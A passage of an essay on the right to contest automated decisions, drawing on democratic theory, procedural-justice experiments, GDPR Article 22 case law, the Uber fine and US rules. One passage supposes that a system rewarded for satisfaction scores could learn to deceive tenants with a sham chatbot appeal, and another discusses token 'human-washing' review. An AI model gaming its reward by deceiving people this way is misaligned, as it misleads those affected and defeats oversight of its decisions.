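Some decisions affect all 1,000 tenants at once, as the lodger rule does. Many theorists of democracy hold that giving everyone an equal say in such decisions expresses their equal standing. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) identify three things that make democratic procedures valuable in themselves:

- **Equality.** Some people hold more power than others, but every citizen has the same right to contribute to the procedure that controls them.
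- **Authorisation.** Officials act with the people's authority and have to answer to them.
- **Participation.** Taking part in public life is itself part of a good life.

Lazar and Manuali conclude that nobody should automate these parts of democracy, and test this conclusion on AI proxies that vote for people. Citizens couldn't develop civic virtue by handing politics over to proxies, even if the proxies predicted everyone's views accurately. Proxies trained on a survey also treat people's views as fixed, whereas citizens who meet their opponents sometimes come to see a question from the other side. Lazar and Manuali value both that experience and the better-considered views it produces.

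The participation argument is the weakest of these for tenants, many of whom would willingly skip a meeting about lodgers even if attending might foster civic virtue. The equality argument is stronger, although proxies need not violate equality. If every tenant had one faithful proxy with one vote, the tenants would be counted equally. But a tenant who could neither instruct nor dismiss her proxy would have no say in the decision, even though her proxy's vote counted as much as any other.

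Lazar and Manuali also explain that people accept losing a vote because they can see the count and understand why they lost. If a language model writes a consensus statement from everyone's opinions, nobody can show the minority how those opinions led to that statement, and a different random setting might have produced another. They report that in one experiment 84% of participants thought the statement assigned to them captured their view of abortion policy excellently or exceptionally well. The other 16% would need some reason to accept an outcome based on it. Engineers could make the result repeatable by fixing the random settings, but the losers still wouldn't know why it favoured the other side.

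In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov (2025) extend this worry to the main methods of giving AI systems values: collecting moral judgements from crowds, training on human ratings, and training on a written constitution. When reasonable people disagree, someone on the losing side needs either a good reason to think the system's answer is right or a good political reason to accept it even if it is wrong. They argue that none of the three methods supplies either, because the people whose judgements train the system are not proven moral experts and were not elected by those on the losing side. If the housing system decides that lodgers' rent counts as income, that decision therefore needs backing from another source, such as a vote by councillors.

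### Judging a procedure by its results

The best case for accommodation denies that people have any basic claim to a procedure. It starts from Joseph Raz's service conception of authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz held that an authority is normally legitimate if people follow the reasons that already apply to them better by obeying it than by deciding for themselves. A tenant, for example, has good reason to want her support calculated correctly, but she may not have time to master the rules. On this view, if she would make more mistakes than the system does, she should accept its figure rather than recalculate it.

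Richard Arneson's *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004) applies a similar standard to political procedures. A vote gives a person some power over other people's lives, and Arneson thinks nobody has a right to such power unless giving it to them produces morally better results. These results include fairness and respect for people's other rights. On this view, people should keep an appeals office as long as it does more good than the alternatives.

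Fighting for a correct decision is also a burden. A tenant who appeals over £40 a month that she was already owed may spend six hours on forms and lose a shift to attend the hearing. If 50 tenants do this, they spend 300 hours on forms alone. The burden is heaviest for people with little time, confidence or English. A defender of accommodation can fairly ask why respecting these tenants should mean giving them more work.

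In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) calls the legal version of this position the Better Decision Argument, which holds that people have a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Cox objects that its supporters assume somebody knows what "better" means. Judges are often unsure what they ought to do even when they know all the facts, and giving a machine a fixed objective can prevent it from taking that uncertainty into account. The objection matters little when a wage figure needs correcting, because everyone agrees what the right answer would be. It matters more when the authority has to decide whether an adult son who sleeps at home three nights a week belongs to the household.

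Raz's theory also supports the managers less than it seems to. He thought authority varies from person to person, so that an expert on drugs may not be bound by the government's rulings on drug safety. A cleaner who works for cash knows more about her wages than any payroll record shows, so the system has no authority over her on that question. Raz added that on some matters, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. In a 2006 essay, he also required that people be able to find out whether an authority is legitimate, which tenants would struggle to do if they never saw the calculations.

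Arneson's argument is strongest against votes, because voters exercise power over other people. A tenant who appeals mostly seeks control over her own claim. Arneson could still deny that she has a basic right to appeal, but not on the grounds that she seeks power over her neighbours.

### A payment day, a home and a hardship fund

Suppose the system predicts that a tenant would prefer to receive her support payment on Thursday, because her bills leave her account on Friday morning, and moves the date. This accommodation is justified because her hypothetical consent is good evidence of what she wants, just as a passenger asleep at the last stop would presumably want to be woken. A hearing would be absurd, and writing to all 1,000 tenants would waste more of their time than it saved. Sovereignty requires only an easy way to change the date back. But if she asks for Friday, the authority can't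 use its model's prediction that she prefers Thursday as a reason to refuse.

A graver case is a decision to end a tenant's support because the authority believes she secretly lives with a partner. She may lose her home. The system predicts that she will object and that the panel will reject her appeal. Hypothetical consent can't justify the decision, since she would refuse. Whether results justify a hearing depends on accuracy. Suppose the authority makes 200 such decisions, each hearing costs £500, and hearings catch every mistake:

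| Accuracy without a hearing | Expected wrong decisions | Cost of hearings per mistake prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | £50,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | £5 million |

At 99% accuracy, Raz and Arneson could both favour hearings, because losing a home is a disaster, but at 99.99% the same reasoning would probably favour spending the £100,000 on rent support. The dignity argument doesn't weaken as accuracy rises. The authority is accusing the tenant of deceit and may take her home, so she has a claim to answer the accusation even if everyone can predict that she will fail. Few of the managers would accept a prediction of their own defence in place of a hearing if they faced such an accusation, though someone who cares only about results will see the tenant's hearing as an expensive formality.

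In the third case, tenants' interests conflict. The authority has £60,000 for hardship payments. One hundred tenants each owe £600 in rent, and the other 900 owe nothing. The system correctly forecasts who would object to each way of dividing the fund:

| Division | Who objects | Each objector's loss | Total loss of objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| £60 for every tenant | 100 tenants in arrears | £540 | £54,000 |
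| £600 for each tenant in arrears | 300 of the others | £60 | £18,000 |

Dividing the fund equally produces fewer objections, but clearing the arrears produces smaller losses. Even perfect forecasts don't make accommodation work here, because meeting one group's objection creates the other's, and the forecasts don't determine whether to minimise the number of objectors or the pounds lost. Individual hearings don't settle it either, since the fund would still be too small however well each tenant explained her position. Raz's test gives everyone a reason to accept some settled division, but doesn't determine which one. The argument from equality is strongest in this case, because if people with equal standing disagree about how to share something, each has a claim to an equal part in deciding.

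But if all 900 tenants without arrears voted for their £60, they would outvote the 100 who might lose their homes. Arneson could say that this is why we must judge procedures by their results. Lazar and Manuali also want constitutional limits that protect basic rights and persistent minorities from majorities. The 100 tenants would then need somewhere to argue that the vote had broken those limits, and the 900 would need a chance to reply.

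## What experiments show about being heard

One practical argument for hearings is that people find it easier to accept losing an appeal or a vote when they have had their say, because they think the decision is fairer. According to the psychologist Tom Tyler, people also obey the law partly because they believe it treats them fairly. If so, the housing authority could lose its tenants' goodwill by closing the appeals office, even if every forecast were right. Psychologists have tested the link between speaking and perceived fairness since the 1970s, and their results support a procedural right less than one might expect.

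### A say that comes too late

In 1977 Robert Folger published an experiment in which boys worked for pay that somebody else set. Some boys could give an opinion on how to divide the money, which Folger called "voice", and the others could not. The voice effect, named after this work, is the finding that people judge a decision fairer when they have had a say in it, sometimes even if their say could not change it.

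People like having a say partly because it may get them a better result, but a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley found that speaking can increase people's sense of fairness even when it cannot change the outcome. The researchers gave 179 students a task with a target. One group could comment on the target before the experimenter set it, another only after hearing that it was final, and a third not at all. Students who spoke beforehand gave the highest fairness ratings, but those who spoke afterwards still gave higher ratings than those who never spoke. The students' sense of control explained only part of the benefit of speaking.

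The students who spoke too late knew the target would stay the same, but they still preferred a procedure that let them comment on it. People seem to value expressing themselves to someone in authority, apart from what they gain by it. *Self Appraisal ‘Voice’ and Perceptions of Justice* (2003) reports two studies in which people assessed their own written assignments after hearing one of three promises about how much their self-assessment might influence their evaluation. The more they appreciated the chance to assess themselves, the fairer they thought the process and the result were. This is weaker evidence than Lind's experiment, since people who already feel well treated may appreciate everything about a process more.

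### A hearing before a machine

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested whether a hearing still helps when the judge is an algorithm. They asked 1,710 Americans to read about John Smith, who wants a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and always loses. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. They described both kinds of judge as highly competent. At a hearing before the algorithm, John speaks to a computer that transcribes his words, and the algorithm assesses his credibility and emotions.

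Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. A second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail story.

| Change to the procedure | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The reasoning is easy to follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

Participants saw algorithms as less fair than human judges, but the gap was not detectably larger when ten years in prison were at stake than when someone wanted his money back. In the second experiment, they thought an algorithm that held a hearing and reasoned clearly was about as fair as a human judge who did neither.

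Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between the benefit of a hearing before a human judge and before an algorithm. In both experiments, though, the estimated benefit was larger with a human judge (0.47 points versus 0.13 in the first, and 0.36 versus 0.23 in the second). They planned the second experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference about the size of the one in the first, so it could have missed a smaller one.

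The researchers also tried to explain why the algorithm scored worse. Participants' doubts about its accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap, and doubts about its thoroughness for 27%. The belief that it understood John's perspective less well accounted for 12%, and the belief that he had less chance to speak for only 2%. These estimates assume that no unmeasured attitude influenced both the beliefs and the fairness ratings, a strong assumption that the researchers could not verify. But if the estimates are roughly right, much of the public's unease about automated decisions will fade as people come to think the systems are accurate. Better forecasts may therefore undermine a defense of appeals that relies on this unease.

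The participants were also observers with no stake in the outcome. Roughly a fifth misremembered whether John had a hearing, which probably reduced the hearing's measured benefit. Nothing in the story indicated that the hearing couldn't affect the decision. The experiments therefore measure the appeal of a hearing that might have changed the outcome, whereas Lind's late speakers were heard only after the decision had been made.

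### Appeals to a bank and a social network

The housing authority's panel hears people after the decision. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) reports an experiment on appeals of this kind. In its scenario, a bank's system rejected Kim's loan application, and 267 participants rated how the bank had treated her application. In one version, Kim could not appeal. In another, she could object and send new information to whoever or whatever had made the first decision. In a third, she could ask a different human to decide afresh from the original information. The scenario also varied in whether the bank explained the rejection, whether an employee checked cases in which the system had low confidence, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

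The chance to appeal clearly raised ratings of procedural fairness, accounting for about 14% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. The two kinds of appeal had about the same effect. Explaining the rejection led people to rate the information Kim received more highly. The employee's checks had no detectable effect on ratings of procedural fairness.

Participants also rated separate aspects of the procedure on a scale from −3 to 3:

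| | No appeal | Original decision-maker reconsiders | New human decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim had a voice | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim had influence over the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

An appeal made the procedure look fairer, mostly because it offered a way to correct mistakes. But every figure is negative, so on average participants still did not think Kim had a voice or any influence.

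The result for the employee's checks may apply only when a human steps in because the machine is unsure. In later research for the same dissertation, Yurrita Semperena found that human intervention did make decisions seem fairer. People's views depended on who the decision-makers were, what type of model they used and where its data came from.

Appeals don't always help. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) compared several designs for appealing social media moderation decisions with having no appeal. Participants wrote their own appeals, but none of the designs improved their ratings of fairness, accountability or trustworthiness, or their feelings of control. In their appeals, participants objected to the decision itself, the purpose of moderating content, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. Reopening one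 decision does little to address those broader complaints. Kim's bank was also fictional, whereas people come to Facebook with years of experience and, as the paper's title suggests, low expectations. That may explain why the same kind of remedy worked in one experiment and failed in the other.

In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, a laboratory study by Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. An interface explained the algorithm's standard of fairness and its results, then let the group change the division. Explaining the standard did not raise perceived fairness by itself, and explaining the results had mixed effects. Being able to change the division consistently raised perceived fairness, partly because people could adapt the result to circumstances the algorithm had missed. Unlike Lind's late speakers, these participants had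 power over the outcome as well as a say. But they were dividing goods among themselves, so the finding may not apply to a tenant who wants more rent support from public money.

### Getting the right answer without asking

The authority's managers could accept all this and still say that tenants would rather have the correct payment than a fair way of disputing the wrong one. Two studies of content moderation support that view. *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation* describes an experiment with 304 TikTok users in Indonesia and 303 in Pakistan. It varied who moderated a post, whether users could contest the decision, and whether the outcome matched what the participant wanted. Of these, a matching outcome raised perceived legitimacy most consistently in both countries. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan,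 Yakhmi and colleagues told US Facebook users that contractors, algorithms, expert panels or juries of users had made moderation decisions. Participants thought expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries, but whether they agreed with a decision mattered more than who had made it.

However, how much people care about the procedure depends on the result. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed earlier research in *An integrative framework* and argued that the effects of procedure and outcome cannot be studied separately. A fair procedure usually matters most to people who get a bad result. A hearing would probably give little satisfaction to the tenant whose refusal became an approval before she saw it, and much more to a tenant whose refusal stands.

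An average can hide this. Suppose closing the office raises fairness ratings by 1 point for each of the 45 tenants whose decisions the system corrects, because they avoid the trouble of appealing, and lowers them by 2 points for each of the five objectors the system missed. The other tenants' ratings stay the same. The average across all 1,000 tenants rises by 0.035 points, so a satisfaction survey would count slightly in favour of closing the office, even though the people who needed it most are worse off.

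The survey also can't show what the 45 think of silent correction, because they don't know that the system first refused them. To find out, researchers could give three groups of tenants the same payment. The first would receive only the approval, the second would also read that the system had predicted their objection and changed its decision, and the third would receive a refusal and overturn it on appeal. If the second group gave lower ratings than the first, accommodation would seem fair partly because it was secret. If the second group were happier than the third, tenants would prefer accommodation to an appeal even when they knew about it, which would be much better evidence for the managers.

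### Reassurance without review

Experiments on mixed procedures, in which a human reviews an algorithm's recommendation and has the final say, pose the greatest difficulty for defenders of appeals. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) compared mixed procedures with purely human and purely algorithmic decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration, in two experiments with 7,651 participants. Adding a human reviewer closed the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the reviewer barely examined the case. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that people viewed mixed decisions much as they viewed human ones, and thought purely AI decisions less fair.

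Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token human oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. The human reviewer closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals.

Suppose the housing authority considers three ways of dealing with unhappy tenants. It could keep the panel, which can overturn decisions. It could pay one clerk to glance at each file and approve whatever the system recommends. Or it could install a chatbot that repeats the tenant's concerns back to her, thanks her and passes nothing on to anyone. If tenants rate all three as equally fair, the authority has no reason based on perceived fairness to prefer the panel, and it has a reason to choose the chatbot because it is cheaper. A system rewarded for high satisfaction scores could learn to deceive tenants this way without anyone planning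 it.

So perceived fairness alone can't justify a right to object. If the purpose of the right is to make people feel fairly treated, anything else that produces that feeling would serve the purpose equally well. This problem doesn't affect the arguments from domination and dignity, because they don't depend on how tenants feel.

Feeling heard still has some value. Lind's late speakers knew they couldn't change the decision and were glad to speak anyway, so an authority might reasonably run a helpline where tenants can talk about its decisions, as long as it tells them that calling can't change those decisions.

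### When people learn that nobody was listening

Defenders of appeals can reply that having a say stops helping once people realize it is empty, and several older studies support this. In 1987, Tyler reported on interviews with Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts. Having a say without influence made people feel more fairly treated only if they thought the authority had considered their views. In experiments that Folger and colleagues published in 1979, having a say no longer helped when participants learned that a peer also thought the outcome unfair. Gerdien de Vries, Karen Jehn and Bart Terwel studied "pseudo voice", in which managers ask for opinions they don't intend to consider. In their 2012 survey, employees who suspected this spoke up less and reported more conflict with colleagues. The survey can't establish which came first, since employees in quarrelsome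 teams may also become more suspicious of their managers.

This seems to conflict with Lind's experiment, in which the late speakers knew they had no influence but could still believe that the experimenter was listening. The studies suggest that people can do without influence more easily than without consideration, so the reply is only partly right. Learning that a decision was final may leave much of the effect intact, while learning that nobody read the letter should remove most of it. Even the second prediction may be too strong, because participants in the 2026 experiments were still reassured after reading about a cursory review. However, they were judging a stranger's case, and might have reacted differently if the reviewer had spent only a few seconds on their own.

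The reply also depends on people finding out that a panel is a sham, and a single tenant has little chance of doing so. Suppose a genuine panel upholds half of all appeals and a sham one upholds none. A tenant who loses has learned very little, since she had an even chance of losing before a genuine panel. If ten tenants compare letters and find that all of them lost, they have strong evidence of a sham, because a genuine panel would reject ten unrelated appeals only about once in 1,000 times. An authority could make the sham harder to detect by granting a few small claims.

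Tenants therefore need to know how often appeals succeed, what kinds of decision the panel overturns and whether the authority carries out its rulings. If they know this and still think the procedure is fair, their opinion is good evidence that it is working. Without this information, a high rating could reflect the chatbot's politeness as easily as the panel's quality.

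## The legal right to contest automated decisions

Tenants may have a legal right to object whether or not they value it. In the European Union this right comes mainly from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. A law could entitle people to a correct decision, in which case a hearing matters only if it might fix a mistake. Or it could entitle them to a procedural step, such as human review, even when the decision was right. A system that granted every valid objection before anyone made it might satisfy the first kind of law but not the second.

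### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them, whether good or bad. A refusal of rent support qualifies because it settles a legal entitlement, but sorting tenants' letters by department would not.

An organisation may still automate such a decision in three situations:

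- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. These are separate rights, so a comment box that nobody has to answer would not be enough.

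As a public body, the housing authority would probably rely on legislation instead. In that case, the three minimum rights don't apply automatically, and the law that authorises the system has to supply the safeguards. Recital 71, an explanatory passage in the GDPR, says these should include a way to challenge the decision. A tenant's right to contest would therefore depend heavily on how carefully her national parliament wrote its housing law.

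Article 22 of the GDPR sets no deadline for a challenge and no standard for judging one. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) quotes two legal scholars who call the right to contest "barely articulated".

### Credit scores and the duty to explain

The Court of Justice of the EU has filled some of these gaps in cases about credit. In the first, a lender refused someone a loan after getting negative information from Schufa, a German credit agency. Schufa disclosed the person's credit score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as trade secrets. It also argued that only lenders made decisions.

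On 7 December 2023 the Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise the lender would owe an explanation that only the agency could give, and the agency would have no duty to give it. The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. An organisation can break it even if nobody invokes it, so an authority can't excuse an unlawful system by showing that no tenant complained.

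In the second case, a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. On 27 February 2025 the Court ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to get a result from their data. Handing over a complex formula isn't enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. It may be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

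### Human intervention that counts

If a person really decides each claim, the decision isn't solely automated and Article 22 doesn't apply. If the system decides alone under one of the article's exceptions, a person may have to review the result afterwards. In both cases, an organisation could be tempted to hire someone to approve the system's output without considering it.

The Dutch data protection authority opened a consultation in March 2025 on what makes human intervention meaningful. According to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, an article on the marketing news site PPC Land, the regulator's draft requires assessors to have real power to overrule the algorithm and to use that power when warranted. This power alone would achieve little at the housing office if a clerk had to approve 1,000 claims in an eight-hour day, because about 29 seconds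 per claim is too little time to open the wage records.

People also have to know that they can ask for a human. In a survey that the Dutch regulator published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents did not know they had this right.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the same regulator fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest penalty yet under the GDPR. The case began with French drivers who had lost access to their accounts. The human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme brought a collective complaint for them in 2020 and expanded it in 2021, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the CNIL, the French regulator. The complaint went to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, there were 171 complainants and the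 conduct took place between 2018 and 2022.

Uber's software tracked drivers' behavior and customer ratings. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, by Sterling for Reuters, reports that the software suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they didn't mean to complete. Low ratings could also lead to suspension and, according to the regulator, persistently low ratings could lead to permanent removal. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

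According to the CNIL, the regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The regulator also found that Uber had told drivers too little about them. The EDPB says Uber has since stopped the violations.

Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment. The company told Sterling that its policies include human reviews and ways for drivers to dispute suspensions. It said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and denied that it had ever automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate, since it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The regulator based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, about €44.5 billion in 2025. The fine is roughly 1.85% of that turnover, and the legal maximum is 4%.

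According to published accounts of the case, the violation was that software cut off drivers' income before any human review. Some of the suspended drivers may well have been inflating fares, but Article 22 protects the review itself, whatever it would have found. Uber's point about disputes doesn't fully answer the finding, because a chance to complain afterwards is a safeguard for decisions that an organisation was allowed to automate in the first place.

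### Changes to the European rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Article 22 would list the conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions, instead of describing a right not to be subject to them. A company could also automate a decision about a contract even if a human could have made it.

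Member states resisted the first change more than the second. In March 2026 the digital rights network EDRi welcomed a draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) lists the Commission's restructuring of Article 22 among the amendments that governments had removed. A later draft, dated 21 May (Council of the EU, 2026), kept the wording about a right, along with human intervention and the right to contest. But its explanatory text still said that a company may automate a contract decision that a human could also take.

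EU governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks with the European Parliament were still to come. The 2018 text was therefore still in force.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the general restriction on automated decisions with permission for most of them, while keeping the rights to human intervention and to contest. The change matters most to people who never complain. The restriction made organisations justify automating their cases at all, whereas now their protection depends more on using the safeguards.

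Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. A person has this right when an organisation relies on the output of a high-risk AI system for a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she thinks the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were, but Article 86 doesn't give her a right to have the decision changed. Unlike Article 22, it covers decisions that a human made with an AI's help. It also covers systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits.

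It is not entirely clear when this right begins. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act's general starting date remained 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. Article 86 is outside the chapter on high-risk duties, which suggests that it began to apply on the general date. But an organisation could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply.

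### Changing the decision or changing yourself

An explanation can help people change their circumstances to get a better decision next time, which researchers call recourse, or help them contest the decision they received. These two purposes are easy to confuse. Suppose the authority refuses a tenant's claim and tells her she would have qualified if she earned £80 a month less. She might give up a shift and apply again. But if the authority has her wages wrong, she needs to contest the decision, because recourse would mean giving up real income to make up for the authority's mistake.

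*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes recourse as forward-looking and contestation as backward-looking. Someone who seeks recourse accepts that the decision was right and wants advice, so she and the organisation can cooperate. If she contests the decision, she thinks it was wrong, and the organisation may not want her to find proof.

A single explanation will rarely give a person both useful advice and evidence of discrimination. Advice is useful only if it concerns something she can change, such as her savings, whereas evidence of discrimination usually concerns something she can't, such as her race or age.

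### Why "you would have been accepted if..." is weak evidence

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of how different data would have changed a result. Organisations like these explanations because they are cheap to produce and don't reveal how the model works. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court thought this kind of explanation might suffice. Both 2026 analyses conclude that counterfactual explanations often don't help people who want to show that a decision was wrong.

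Freiesleben and colleagues prove a limit on what counterfactual explanations can establish. Suppose the authority refuses to pay a tenant who earns £1,610 a month and says it would have paid her at £1,600. She replies that two people with almost the same wages should get the same answer. If she is right, one of the two answers is wrong, but it might be the hypothetical payment at £1,600, so she hasn't shown that the authority was wrong to refuse her. She may also be wrong about the principle, because some sharp cutoffs are justified. For example, a bank can lend to an 18-year-old and refuse a 17-year-old who is otherwise identical.

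Other popular tools have the same weakness. LIME, for example, estimates how much each fact raised or lowered the result among cases similar to hers. If its estimates suggest that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances, the model is probably misjudging some cases, but perhaps not hers.

Huang and Grote point to the more practical problem that many counterfactuals are true at once and most are useless to a challenger. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If the bank tells her the debt ratio at which she would have qualified, she can see that hers is already lower and spot the mistake. A different explanation, such as one about her years in her job, could be equally true but not help her find it. She would find the error much more reliably if she could check her record.

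Discrimination is harder still to detect. A model that rejects a Black woman might also reject her if she were white or if she were a man, yet accept her if she were a white man. Finding this out requires testing both changes together. With ten characteristics that should not matter, each with one alternative, there are 1,023 combinations to test. An organisation that chooses which explanation to give can also pick the most harmless one.

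### Evidence that could overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that should persuade a decision-maker by its own standards. The case of the tenant whom the authority suspects of secretly living with a partner illustrates how they work.

One kind is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, and different choices can produce models that perform equally well overall but give different answers about particular people. Suppose the authority trains 100 such models, and 70 predict that the tenant lives with a partner while 30 predict that she doesn't. Whichever answer her data support, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so if her data are accurate, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. The researchers think people should be told this figure for their own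 case, though producing it means training and checking many models.

Another ground for contesting the decision is that it relied on wrong data. The tenant then needs to see the data the authority holds about her, and to rerun the model with the correct facts to find out whether the result changes.

She may also have evidence that the model never considered, such as a lease showing that her supposed partner rents a flat in another city. The conclusion is then wrong even if the data in the file are accurate and the model read them properly. This kind of challenge is the hardest to automate because nobody has trained the model to weigh a lease, so she has to persuade a person that it matters.

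Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably gives people access to all three already. Their reading is plausible for wrong data, and for new evidence, since the GDPR lets people express their point of view. It is more ambitious for disagreement between models, where it goes well beyond what the Court required of Dun & Bradstreet. Their account also leaves out challenges to the rules themselves, so it would not help a tenant who thinks the authority shouldn't count lodgers' rent as income.

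Huang and Grote require less evidence, only enough to trigger a review, so a suspicious counterfactual can be useful. They propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the system. They limit the questions because unrestricted use could expose other people's data or allow someone to copy the model. Employing case workers adds expense, which removes much of the appeal of counterfactuals to organisations.

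The two standards are reasonably compatible, because an appeals office can open a case on weak evidence and require stronger evidence before it changes the decision.

### Hearings in American and European courts

American constitutional law is divided on whether a hearing matters when the decision was correct. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the procedure a government owes depends partly on the risk of error and on how much extra safeguards would reduce it. Mashaw criticised this test, which favours managers with an accurate system.

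Once the government owes someone a hearing, it can't defend skipping it by proving that she would have lost. *Carey v. Piphus* (1978) concerned two Chicago students whose schools had suspended them without a hearing. The Supreme Court said that the right to a hearing does not depend on the merits of a person's case. Even if the suspensions were justified, the students could recover nominal damages of up to one dollar for the missing hearing.

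The Court of Justice has been less generous about the remedy for breaching the right to be heard. In *G. and R.* (2013), Dutch officials had extended two men's immigration detention without properly hearing them. The Court ruled that the men should be released because of this breach only if a hearing might have produced a different outcome. A person whose right to be heard is ignored may therefore get no remedy if a hearing would not have changed the result.

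### State laws in the United States

American states have written newer rules for automated decisions, mostly aimed at companies. Colorado passed an AI act in 2024 and postponed it the following year, before it took effect. The original act let people who received an adverse decision about matters such as housing, jobs or loans learn the main reasons, correct wrong data and appeal, with human review "if technically feasible". Unlike the rights in Article 22, these applied only to adverse decisions.

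California's privacy regulations, which companies must follow for automated decisions from January 2027, generally let people opt out of having a machine make a significant decision about them. A company doesn't have to offer this opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision. California's governor signed a newer law on automated decisions at work, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027.

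### Whether granting predicted objections would comply

The tenant whose refusal the system replaced with an approval would have had nothing to appeal under Colorado's original scheme, because she never received an adverse decision. The American constitutional cases wouldn't help her either, since the government took nothing from her. Under rules like these, the authority could lawfully reduce the number of people with a right to a hearing by silently granting objections.

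Article 22 is more demanding. The letter that grants her support has legal effects too, so the authority needs a legal basis for automating it. The authority also cannot treat its forecast as her point of view, because she has the right to express that herself.

The forecast may also create a new decision to contest. If the system corrects a mistake only for the neighbour it predicts will object, the probability of objecting determines who gets paid, much as Schufa's score determined who got a loan. The other neighbour would have good grounds to ask how the authority calculated that probability.

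In the earlier example, the system also missed five of the 50 tenants who would have objected. Those five received adverse decisions, so both Colorado's original scheme and the safeguards in European law would require a way for them to challenge those decisions. The authority would have to offer the same process to all 1,000, since it can't tell in advance which five the system will miss.

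## How appeals against automated decisions work in practice

A right to contest a decision protects only the people who manage to use it. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, by Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui, sets out the steps involved. An organisation has to tell the person about its decision, tell her that she can challenge it, explain its reasons and give her a way to file a challenge, which somebody then has to review. The organisation also has to carry out the reviewer's ruling and, if a faulty rule caused the mistake, change the rule for everyone else. Figures from US health insurers and European social media platforms show roughly where people drop out.

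### Denied health insurance claims

On HealthCare.gov, the US government's marketplace for people who buy their own health insurance, insurers denied about 19% of claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks in 2024. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research group KFF, shows that few of these denials were appealed.

| Stage | Claims in 2024 | Per 100,000 denials |
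|---|---|---|
| Insurer denied the claim | about 85 million | 100,000 |
| Patient appealed to the insurer | at least 262,982 | 309 |
| Insurer upheld its denial | 165,863 | 195 |
| Patient appealed to an outside reviewer | at least 5,881 | 7 |

Many of these patients probably had nothing worth appealing. Some denials were for duplicate claims, and sometimes a doctor submits a new claim that the insurer pays. But many people also don't know their rights. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 34% of marketplace customers knew they could take a denial to an outside reviewer.

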